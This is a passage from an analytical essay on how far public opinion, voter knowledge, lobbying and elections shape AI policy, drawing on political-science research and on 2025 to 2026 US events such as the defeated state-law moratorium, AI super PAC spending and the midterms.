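The 2014 regression didn't use the restricted set of policies. Enns's separate objection to it is that the result depends on how much of the similarity between average citizens' and elites' answers comes from survey error. Nobody knows the true amount, and Enns thinks Gilens and Page's estimate is almost certainly too high. The near-zero coefficient could still be right, but it can't be confirmed from these data.

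When Enns treated the public as one group, policy followed opinion even after he allowed for interest groups. The coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that could be due to chance. This is only partly reassuring, because the views of the whole public correlate at 0.95 with those of people at the 90th income percentile. A government that listened only to the affluent would therefore produce a similar result.

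The statistician Andrew Gelman wondered whether the correction changed the political conclusion much. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires”* (2026), a published exchange with Enns, Gelman pointed out that proposals are still more likely to become law when affluent people like them more than others do. Enns doubted that this is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17 percent of affluent people and 6 percent of the poorest supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. The cut counts as a policy the affluent preferred, although the great majority of them opposed it.

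Enns suspects that something else explains the higher success rate, such as organized interests, the very rich or politicians' own views. He and Gelman agree that the data provide no information about the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. The head of an AI company has far more money and much better access to officials, and neither Gilens and Page nor Enns measured the influence of such people.

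### Do politicians know what their voters think?

Politicians who want to follow their voters need to know what those voters want. In 2018 the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron reported that American politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Researchers disagree about why. Conservatives may be better organized and so more likely to be heard, or politicians may listen more to the kinds of people they think deserve attention. Politicians seem to make smaller errors on issues that voters care about.

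Correcting such errors can change how legislators vote. Enns recommends experiments as one way to avoid the problems in Gilens's data, and cites one that Daniel Butler and David Nickerson ran in New Mexico. They surveyed voters about a spending proposal before the state legislature, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Because they were chosen at random, the difference probably came from the information. Without random selection, the legislators who read the surveys might have been the ones who already cared more about their voters.

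The experiment covered one proposal in one state, and a senator under pressure from AI companies and her own party's leaders might ignore the same information. Still, the experiment suggests that some politicians fail to respond to their voters because they don't know what those voters want, and a survey can correct that fairly cheaply. A national poll on AI is much less useful for this purpose, because a legislator from rural Ohio can learn very little from it about her own district.

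### Why demand can fade after a small success

Public opinion also reacts to what governments do. In the thermostatic model, people compare how much policy they want with how much they think they have, and call for more or less depending on the difference. Researchers write this as *R* = *P\** − *P*, where *R* is the demand for more policy, *P\** is the preferred level and *P* is the actual level.

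Suppose the residents of a town want their library to open six evenings a week, and it opens on two. If the council adds three evenings, residents will want only one more instead of four. A pollster will then find much less support for longer hours, even though residents still want six evenings in total.

In many policy areas, though not all, public demand for more government action falls after the government does more. Policy also tends to change after preferences do. These patterns are evidence against the idea that politicians simply persuade the public to want what they already planned to do, because successful persuasion would make support rise along with policy. But wealthy or well-organized groups could still be influencing both voters and legislators, for instance through the news and research that both rely on.

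The model also requires people to notice what the government has done. On most issues they have only a rough idea, and they can be confused about who is responsible. For example, when a state acts, its residents may ask less of the national government, even if they wanted both to act.

How well governments respond to these signals depends partly on their structure. Coalition governments seem to respond less between elections, perhaps because the parties have already committed to an agreement. Countries in which a president and a legislature share power seem to respond more, because each can correct the other. For example, American presidents' proposals for defense spending followed public opinion over time, and Congress then moved the budgets closer to what people wanted. A president who makes AI policy by executive order faces less of this correction.

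### Who wins when nobody is watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper found that business tends to get its way when an issue is obscure. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters seldom follow the rules, so political parties had little to gain by taking an interest. Managers largely got the rules they wanted because they lobbied well and legislators deferred to their knowledge of the subject.

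Culpepper calls this "quiet politics." Expertise matters less once an issue becomes prominent, because a politician who sides with business may have to defend the choice to angry voters. This fits Page and Shapiro's finding that policy follows opinion most closely on prominent issues. It may also help explain why Barabas found so little connection between opinion and policy across the whole national agenda, most of which voters never hear about.

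Public attention to an issue can fade from one stage of policymaking to the next. Legislatures often pass fairly general laws and leave officials to work out the details, and interest groups concentrate much of their effort on that later stage. By then most reporters have moved on to another story, and voters may reasonably believe they have won.

### The gap between AI policy and public preferences

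In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) compared what people want from AI regulation with what governments are doing. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

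People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This figure understates the preference, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal roughly 60 percent of the time. This is a clear majority, but considerably smaller than in polls where the only question is whether AI needs regulation. People also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, though these preferences were only about a quarter as strong.

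The results differed between countries. Americans, Britons and Germans had some of the strongest preferences for safety, and all three preferred governments to firms. Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in China preferred national ones. The Chinese preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

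Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI policy is systematically out of line with what citizens want. They judge the European Union's approach to be closest to public preferences and the American approach to be furthest from them. The American approach emphasizes innovation and leaves much to the market, and both positions conflict with what Americans themselves want. China's approach favors national control, which departs from the seven-country average but matches what Chinese respondents said they wanted.

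The American gap doesn't seem to come from officials listening to educated professionals instead of everyone else. Across the seven countries, respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared somewhat less about safety than others did, but they still preferred it to innovation, and they were more inclined to want governments in charge. If this holds in the United States, a market-led policy suits neither group, so its support must come from a narrower group, such as the industry or the politicians in office. Lundgren and Tallberg's comparison of these groups was exploratory, so it gives a reason to look for such influence but doesn't prove it.

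A gap between policy and public opinion at one moment also doesn't prove that governments are unresponsive. Gilens and Page allowed four years for each policy to pass, and many people formed their views on AI only recently. The evidence of unresponsiveness would be stronger if American policy stayed the same for several years while a large majority kept asking for something else. Similarly, the European Union's policy may match public opinion better because officials listened to the public, or only because they happened to agree with it.

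Lundgren and Tallberg's results give some reason to expect opinion to keep changing. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky and unpredictable and expected it to affect them personally. New incidents or a wave of layoffs could therefore lead people to want more regulation.

If opinion on AI works like a thermostat, people's demand for more regulation depends on the gap between how much they want and how much they think they have. A campaign for strict rules could therefore lose momentum by winning a modest law. Suppose people want regulation at 8 on some scale and think they have 2. A law that protects children from chatbots might raise the second figure to 5 and halve the demand for more, even if it did nothing about the most powerful models. Demand might recover only after a serious accident of the kind the campaign had hoped to prevent, which could raise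 the amount people want to 10.

Inertia is also a bigger problem for people who want new rules on AI than the figures for ordinary policies suggest. In Gilens and Page's data, changes that at least 80 percent of average citizens favored happened only 47 percent of the time. Changes that elites favored as strongly happened 52 percent of the time, so the rich often failed too. A tax usually stays the same when Congress doesn't act, but without a law on AI, companies go on building more capable systems, so inaction favors the developers. Inertia helps the public only when someone proposes to remove an existing protection.

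Quiet politics is likely to matter most after a popular law passes. Whether to regulate AI at all now gets wide public attention, but the details of a law get little, and the companies' engineers understand those details far better than most legislators do. With the backing of 80 percent of voters, a legislature could require independent safety tests for every new frontier model. An agency could then decide, at a hearing that almost nobody attends, that testers count as independent even if the developer chooses and pays them.

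## How many people need to understand AI, and how well?

A campaigner who wants the public to influence AI has to decide how much to explain, and to how many people. Most people will never take the time to follow the arguments between researchers, but they can sometimes choose sensibly while knowing very little, depending on what they are choosing.

### Why most voters stay uninformed

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) argued that ignorance of politics is usually rational. Learning about an issue takes time, and it benefits a voter only if it leads her to choose the better party and her vote then decides the election, which almost never happens.

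Suppose a good AI law would be worth $10,000 to a nurse in Ohio, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it passes. Finding out which candidate would pass it is then worth one cent to her (0.000001 × $10,000). Even if the law were worth $1 million to her, finding out would be worth only a dollar, and the evening she would spend reading about AI is worth more to her than that. She will still pick up what Downs called "free" information from the car radio or colleagues, but she has no selfish reason to look for more.

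Everyone might be better off if most voters were well informed, because parties would have to offer better policies. But each voter would benefit from those policies whether or not they had done any reading, so few people bother to inform themselves.

This calculation counts only her own gain. If she cares as much about each of 340 million other Americans as about herself, and the law is worth as much to each of them, the one cent becomes $3.4 million. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may therefore have a strong reason to study it before voting, if studying it makes her more likely to pick the right side. Few people seem to think about their vote this way.

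Downs allowed for four kinds of people who might rationally become well informed: those who enjoy politics, those who expect an extremely close election, those who want to influence other voters, and lobbyists. People who try to persuade others choose which facts to pass on, so they can mislead without saying anything false. Persuasion also costs money, and Downs concluded that when voters are poorly informed, people with money have more political influence than their own votes would give them. If most people learn about AI only from information that reaches them for free, what they learn will depend a lot on who pays to distribute it.

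### What Lippmann and Dewey disagreed about

In *The Phantom Public* (1925), the journalist Walter Lippmann did not think education could solve this problem. He admitted that he followed public affairs for a living and still couldn't form a worthwhile opinion on every question. New problems also appear faster than schools can teach people about them. He concluded that the public does not govern but occasionally steps in during a crisis to support one side against another, and soon loses interest. To choose a side, it needs what he called "coarse signs," such as whether a party to the dispute follows a clear rule or does as it likes.

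The philosopher John Dewey reviewed Lippmann's work favorably, then gave his own view in lectures that became a book in 1927. Scholars later called this the Lippmann-Dewey debate, but Lippmann never replied. Schudson (2008), in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, also argues that Lippmann wanted experts to give elected officials accurate information and leave the decisions to them, not to rule, as is commonly believed. Lippmann thought everyone was an outsider on most subjects, not that ordinary people were stupid. By that reasoning, an AI researcher may be as lost as anyone else on farm subsidies.

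Dewey agreed that experts should do the technical research, but he feared that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the people they serve. A shoemaker may know best how to mend a shoe, but the person wearing it knows where it pinches. Dewey argued that ordinary citizens only have to judge what the experts' findings mean for their common concerns. He thought they could do this much better with good information and more chances to discuss it.

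Dewey's argument is strongest for harms that people have already experienced. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software knows things about it that its designer doesn't. Nobody has yet lived through a loss of control to a superintelligence, so ordinary people have no such knowledge of that danger. Lippmann's account suggests that the public notices a danger only once there is an obvious crisis. If he is right, the public can help prevent an AI catastrophe only if smaller, visible accidents come first.

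### Voting by cues

Uninformed voters can sometimes compensate by learning who supports a proposal. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated measures to reform car insurance. The insurance industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign, some of it through groups that appeared to represent consumers. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, analyzed a survey of these voters and found that badly informed people who knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed people.

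Lupia's measure of knowledge was flawed because people who left an answer blank could earn points for not choosing a wrong one. A later reanalysis gave no credit for blanks and subtracted points for wrong answers. The table compares three groups with voters who knew both the measures and the industry's position. Each figure is the average gap in voting, in percentage points, across the five measures.

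| What the voters knew | Gap on the original scale | Gap on the corrected scale |
|---|---|---|
| The industry's position, but little about the measures | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| A lot about the measures, but not the industry's position | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| Little about the measures and not the industry's position | 27.5 | 26.3 |

The correction makes Lupia's result less dramatic, but voters who knew only the industry's position still came closest to the best-informed group, closer than people who knew much more about what the measures would do.

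This doesn't prove that they voted well. Lupia's survey tested whether people knew which measure contained which policy, and someone could know that without knowing whether the policy would lower premiums. Both groups may also have voted alike simply because they disliked insurance companies.

Lupia and his colleague Mathew McCubbins later argued that a reasoned choice requires being able to predict the consequences of an action, which takes much less than full information. They compared this to medicine, which people take without knowing everything about it (Newswise, 1998). A patient can rely on a doctor who knows the subject and has good reason to give honest advice. Political cues are often less reliable. In 1976, President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale without removing the husk, and the political scientist Samuel Popkin thought this gave Mexican American voters good reason to be suspicious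 of him. But Bartels pointed out in *How smart is the American voter?* that nobody knows whether Ford cared less about these voters' concerns than his rival, Ronald Reagan, did.

A voter who distrusts AI companies might support any bill they oppose. This would work fairly well if companies openly fought every strict law. But a company might endorse a weak bill to head off a stronger one, or do what the California insurers did and pay a group with a friendly name to campaign for it. The voter would then need a better cue, such as the view of a consumer organization she already trusts.

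Many people will take their cue on AI policy from a political party. In three experiments on national samples, Bullock (2007) found that knowing a party's position influenced even extremely well-informed people. But information about the policy itself usually had a much larger effect, so it's still worth explaining what an AI bill would do.

### When mistakes cancel out

A large group can also choose well when most of its members know very little. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter has a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 58 percent of the time in a group of 101, about 74 percent in a group of 1,001, and about 98 percent in a group of 10,001.

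Even pure guessing does little harm if it is random. Imagine a million people voting on whether to require safety tests for AI. Of these, 900,000 know nothing and toss a coin, so about 450,000 vote each way. The other 100,000 understand the question and favor the tests by 60,000 to 40,000. The tests win by about 20,000 votes. The coin tossers' margin will rarely exceed 2,000 votes, so the informed tenth of the electorate decides the result.

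Now suppose the 900,000 have all seen the same misleading advertisement, and 52 percent of them vote against the tests. Their margin of 36,000 votes against outweighs the margin of 20,000 in favor. A shared error that shifts the uninformed voters by only two percentage points can defeat a clear majority of the people who understand the question.

Voters often make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence and ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even a secret ballot doesn't make people's mistakes independent. It stops them from copying each other's votes, but one false report can still mislead thousands who never meet. Partisanship can have a similar effect. In a 1988 survey described in The American Prospect, most strong Democrats said inflation had worsened under President Reagan, though it had fallen from 13.5 percent to 4.1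 percent. In 1996 most Republicans said the federal deficit had grown under President Clinton, though it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion.

The political scientist Larry Bartels tested how far cues and canceling errors make up for ignorance. Using surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992, he estimated how each respondent would have voted if fully informed, based on the votes of better-informed people with similar backgrounds. Respondents' actual probability of voting for a given candidate differed from this estimate by an average of about ten percentage points. Many of the errors canceled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Effects of that size could decide a close election.

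Bartels's estimates assume that uninformed people would vote like their better-informed peers if they learned more. But the two groups may differ in other ways, such as cognitive ability, that are hard to separate from knowledge in the surveys. *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011), a blog post, discusses a 2011 *Public Opinion Quarterly* article that also challenged the usual view of how much political information matters. The true effect of ignorance could be smaller than Bartels found.

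The number of people who know little about AI may matter less than whether they all make the same mistake. Many people might underrate AI because the only chatbot they have tried was weak, or overrate it because they are thinking of a film. Correcting one widespread mistake could improve the public's choices more than teaching a few enthusiasts a great deal.

A well-informed minority can also shift the overall result of a poll. This is because, according to *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, people who know little about a subject more often give no opinion or answer at random. Informed people also tend to be richer, so a poll on a technical question may exaggerate how widely the public shares the views of the affluent.

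### Why a committed few can outweigh a majority

An issue public is the minority of citizens who follow one issue closely and act on it. Downs observed that people with an intense interest in a policy are more likely to vote on that policy alone, so a government that wants votes must pay more attention to them than to people who consider it one issue among many.

Suppose a senator leads her opponent by 52 percent to 48. If 3 percent of all voters switch from her to her opponent because of AI, she loses by 51 to 49. Each switch takes a vote from her and gives one to her opponent, so the margin moves by 6 points. If the same people stayed home instead, she would still win, by 49 votes to 48 out of every 97.

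A large majority that cares little about an issue can have less influence than a small minority that cares a lot. Suppose 70 percent of voters want AI regulation, but only one in a hundred of them would change their vote to get it. Another 10 percent oppose regulation, and one in five of them would change their vote to stop it. A senator who supported regulation could gain at most 0.7 percent of the electorate and lose up to 2 percent. She would be safer opposing it, even though a poll would show voters favoring it seven to one.

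An issue public usually has to be larger than 3 percent of the electorate for 3 percent of voters to switch, because some of its members already planned to vote for the senator's opponent. If half of the people who vote on AI were already against her, the issue public would have to be 6 percent of the electorate. People on the other side of the issue may also switch toward her. If 2 percent of voters did so while 3 percent switched away, she would lose a net 1 percent of voters and keep her seat by two points.

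The senator may give way before the election if she believes these voters exist. But she has to guess whether they do, and lobbyists often exaggerate how many people they speak for. Downs thought a sensible government would discount such claims without ignoring them. Campaigners may therefore be more likely to persuade her with the names of 4,000 people in her state who have promised to base their vote on AI than with a national poll.

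Most members of an issue public don't need to understand how AI works. They need to know only which candidate is on their side, and they can learn that from an endorsement. But somebody has to read the bills and decide whom to endorse, and that person needs to understand much more.

### Is 3.5 percent enough?

Activists often cite a more precise figure for how many people a movement needs: 3.5 percent of the population. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth observed that no government had withstood a campaign in which that share took part at its peak. Robson (2019), in *The '3.5% rule'*, popularized the claim with examples such as the peaceful protests that ended Ferdinand Marcos's rule in the Philippines in 1986.

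The figure comes from research that Chenoweth began with Maria Stephan. They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) later warned against treating 3.5 percent as a law and identified at least one clear exception. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Most nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5 percent.

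Even a perfect record would have been weaker evidence than it sounds, because few campaigns have grown that large. If 20 had, and each had a 14 percent chance of failing, all 20 would still win about one time in twenty. The data may also be incomplete. According to the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*, Alexei Anisin said the dataset left out failed nonviolent uprisings. Chenoweth and a colleague have since expanded and corrected the dataset.

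Turnout itself may not be what causes a movement to win, either. In a passage quoted by the activist resource site Commons Library, Chenoweth calls mass participation "the tip of the iceberg," because many more people usually support a movement than join it in the street. Organization, momentum and good leadership help a movement both reach 3.5 percent and win. A group that brought out the same number of people without that organization and wider support might achieve much less.

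In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is more than 11 million people. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group, points out that the figure refers to peak participation, not a running total. Between 15 and 26 million people joined the Black Lives Matter protests in the summer of 2020, but not all at once. The Stop the AI Race protest was far smaller.

There are also good reasons to doubt that a pattern among campaigns against governments applies to technology policy. Successful campaigns often win over people the government depends on. If soldiers refuse to fire and officials stop carrying out orders, a dictator can fall within days. A crowd outside an AI company doesn't have the same effect unless engineers, suppliers or customers also stop cooperating. The company may be able to continue its work abroad, and its competitors can carry on even if it stops. And while a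 dictator has to fall only once, a rule on AI has to survive later elections and years of lobbying.

On the other hand, changing one law is a much smaller demand than removing a government, and an elected politician may give in to far fewer people than a dictator would. The share of people needed for AI could therefore be well below or well above 3.5 percent. Climate campaigners have already faced this problem. Extinction Rebellion adopted the 3.5 percent rule, and *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* sympathetically criticizes how the group used it.

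A movement also needs more than a large number of people. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab lists five other ingredients: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a convincing story, money and networks, and a political system open to change. In June 2025 it thought no mass movement had formed around AI safety, partly because people were more infatuated with the technology than afraid of it. Americans have since become familiar with some alarming incidents, but a movement needs leaders and money as well as worried people.

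### Blocking and designing

People need to know much less to block a proposal than to design one. Lippmann thought the public could only line up for or against what others had proposed, but opposition is often enough to block a proposal. Residents who distrust AI companies can vote against a data center without knowing what a training run is. Voters can also deter a legislature from giving AI companies immunity from lawsuits, even though one voter may fear for his job and another for the human race.

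To design a safety rule, legislators must decide whether it covers models above a certain size or models with certain abilities, who tests them, which results prevent a release, and whether the rule applies to models that a company uses only internally. A mistake on any of these points could make the rule useless. A few hundred people with detailed knowledge might be enough to write it, but a million people who know only that AI is dangerous couldn't replace them.

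This makes it harder to stop AI development than to stop a bill. Companies can keep building until a government acts, so a halt requires passing a law, and probably an international agreement. Almost anyone can understand "Don't build superintelligence", but someone still has to define what companies must not build, find a way to detect violations, and decide when the halt ends. Public distrust could create demand for such a law without producing a workable one.

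The people who write the rule also need the public's trust, because voters can't check the details themselves. Many of those who know most about frontier models work for the companies the rule would restrict. An independent scientist might be easier to trust, but she may not have seen the most advanced systems. If she warns that a bill's tests are worthless, it will help only if voters have heard of her and can tell her apart from an expert the industry pays to say the opposite.

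## Can voters change AI policy through elections?

Voters can change AI policy by replacing policymakers or by making them afraid of losing elections. This fear may have influenced the US Senate in July 2025, sixteen months before the midterm elections, when it voted 99 to 1 against a measure that the White House and much of the AI industry wanted.

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

The measure was a moratorium that would have kept states from regulating AI for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Supporters argued that companies couldn't follow 50 sets of rules, and that a pause would give Congress time to write one national set. In May 2025 the House passed the moratorium as part of President Trump's 940-page tax and spending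 bill, and few people noticed it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted two weeks later that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it.

Opposition grew only after the House vote, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Seventeen governors and 37 state attorneys general wrote to Senate Republican leaders. Labor unions, religious organizations and more than 100 consumer or children's advocacy groups also objected, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). So did parents whose children had died after being harmed online. Governors also didn't want to lose power to Washington, and advocates warned that states that kept regulating AI could lose federal broadband money.

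The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, so the opponents needed four Republicans if every Democrat joined them. They could already count on Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. The next most likely was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a critic of the moratorium. But on the Sunday before the vote, she agreed to a compromise with the moratorium's sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas. Their version would last five years, and they meant it to exempt state laws that protect children or stop people from copying an artist's voice or likeness.

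That night the legal research group LawAI produced an analysis suggesting the text might not spare those laws. On Monday, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders. The same day, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis went on former Trump aide Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators and reject what he called "AI amnesty."

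Both men also worked in private. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Bannon phoned Blackburn to promise his audience's support, while Davis pressed the White House to keep Trump quiet. Blackburn abandoned the compromise that evening. Susan Collins of Maine then became the fourth Republican to oppose the moratorium, and Trump never spoke up for it. By about four in the morning the other Republicans had given up, and even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Far fewer senators objected to the moratorium than the 99 who voted to remove it. A day earlier, it had seemed to have enough support to pass.

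Ordinary voters supplied only part of the pressure. By Davis's own count, reported to Nguyen, 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. If they had been spread evenly among the 53 Republicans, each office would have heard from about 57 people. That may be a lot in one day, but 3,000 people are only about one American in 113,000. Blackburn's office also denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

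The calls probably had more influence because the callers agreed with other people whom senators listened to. A Republican senator who could have ignored 57 voters had also heard from most of his party's governors, and the president wasn't asking him to hold firm. Insiders wrote the legal analysis, negotiated with Blackburn and lobbied the White House. They could also warn senators that voters would be angry, and the calls made that warning believable.

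The outcome doesn't show that voters would defend laws against extreme risks from AI. Blackburn was willing to accept the moratorium while she thought it spared laws protecting children and artists. Transformer guessed that a moratorium covering only laws against extreme risks would have passed. Nobody has tested this, but it fits what Blackburn did.

The dispute continued after the vote. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many state laws, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. By then Blackburn herself had proposed a bill combining preemption with protections for children and creators. Schneier on Security's *As the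 US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters favored a role for both state and federal regulators.

### What the AI super PACs achieved

Super PACs are political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. In 2026 two networks of them, Leading the Future and Public First, fought over AI regulation, both with money from the technology industry. This Public First is not the British polling firm of the same name. The table gives the networks' results, which come mostly from NDTV Profit.

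| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

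These totals are hard to reconcile with an independent count. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the researcher Molly White, found that all AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate seats. The count leaves out state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

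Leading the Future's higher win rate is very weak evidence that its money worked, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 25 percent chance. It can expect about 41 winners (40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 = 41.2) even if its spending has no effect. To measure the effect of the money, we would need to know how many of the winners would have lost without it, which may be none.

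Spending on a safe seat may still buy access, since a grateful member of Congress is more likely to take a donor's call. But it doesn't guarantee support for the donor's policies. The winning candidate in Florida, Byron Donalds, supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. In Utah, Ben McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, called for federal guardrails.

A contested race is a better test of the money's influence. The most expensive was the June primary for a Democratic stronghold in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. AI and technology groups spent more than $29 million for and against him, according to WYSU (2026). Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15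 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

The network that spent more lost, and the voters replaced one supporter of AI safety with another. The industry could still call the result a victory, since it had helped to stop one of its best-known opponents. But its attacks may have helped Bores for a time. Shortly before the primary, WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* reported that the many advertisements seemed mostly to have raised his profile in a crowded field.

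White thought the spending was largely a warning to other candidates who might support strict rules. If so, it seems to have deterred few. Dozens of Democrats won in November on platforms critical of the technology industry, among them Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written major state AI laws. The attack on Bores also cost Leading the Future money. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after an outcry from OpenAI employees, and a prominent Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

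In the general election, a group closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million trying to save Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Graham's defeat was a setback for the industry's donors, but Republicans lost across the country that night, including in races where AI groups had spent nothing.

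### Did AI change how people voted?

In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor, 56 percent in all. News reports disagree on whether the question mentioned AI or only data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher among voters' concerns.

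The 56 percent figure doesn't measure how many votes AI changed, because people may name an issue as a major factor and still vote as they always do. If 56 of 100 voters call AI a major factor, but 54 of those would have chosen the same party anyway, AI changed only two votes. That could decide a close race, but it is far fewer than 56.

According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republican voters opposed a new data center in their area but still voted for Republican candidates by a large margin.

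The best statistical case that AI helped Democrats comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among people who opposed data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition to data centers was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

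This makes it more likely that the issue changed some votes, but people's choice of party could instead have shaped their views on the issue. Democratic candidates spent much of the year attacking data centers, while Trump defended them. Someone who had already decided to vote Democratic over the price of gasoline might then have adopted her party's view of data centers. A single survey in August can't show which came first. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with similar Democrats who didn't, to see which group gained more votes since the previous election.

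People also worry about data centers for several different reasons. In the same survey, 28 percent of respondents mentioned harm to the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or its makers. A vote against a data center may therefore have little to do with how powerful AI should become.

Other evidence suggests that AI mattered less than the exit polls imply. Earlier in the autumn, the pollster David Shor ranked it 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime, even after a sudden rise in public attention (thezvi, *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*). Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, said that the Iran war and its effects at home were among the top factors for voters, and that the party's association with the industry added to its problems (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues,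 *Big Tech goes down with GOP*).

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That seems about right nationally, though a few close contests may be exceptions, such as Ohio's Senate race, where Sherrod Brown repeatedly attacked Jon Husted over tax breaks for data centers.

Transformer also thought that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. This is consistent with its other judgment, because a party that wins because of war and high prices also gains control of AI policy. Some Republicans also changed course before the election as opposition to data centers grew. In 2025, Texas governor Greg Abbott wanted his state to be the center of AI development. In 2026, he promised to stop issuing permits for data centers, but he still lost the election.

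### From a majority to a law

Congress did very little on AI before the midterms. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that in June 2026 many Democrats preferred to wait for an election that might give them more control over any bill. By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for more government oversight, and Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy."

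Public anger over electricity prices pushed one bill forward. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which Husted backed while fighting to keep his seat, passed the House by 417 votes to 3. It aimed to make companies, rather than households, pay for the new power infrastructure that data centers need. But it only required state regulators to *consider* such a standard, and most Senate Democrats called it toothless. According to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, they blocked the bill even though the vote was 57 to 43 in its favor.

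A bill can fail with 57 votes because most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. This lets 41 senators block a bill by prolonging debate, a tactic called a filibuster. Here, the senators who wanted stricter rules filibustered a weak bill. Republicans can do the same to strong bills once Democrats control both houses in January 2027.

On September 29, five weeks before the election, Trump signed a voluntary accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

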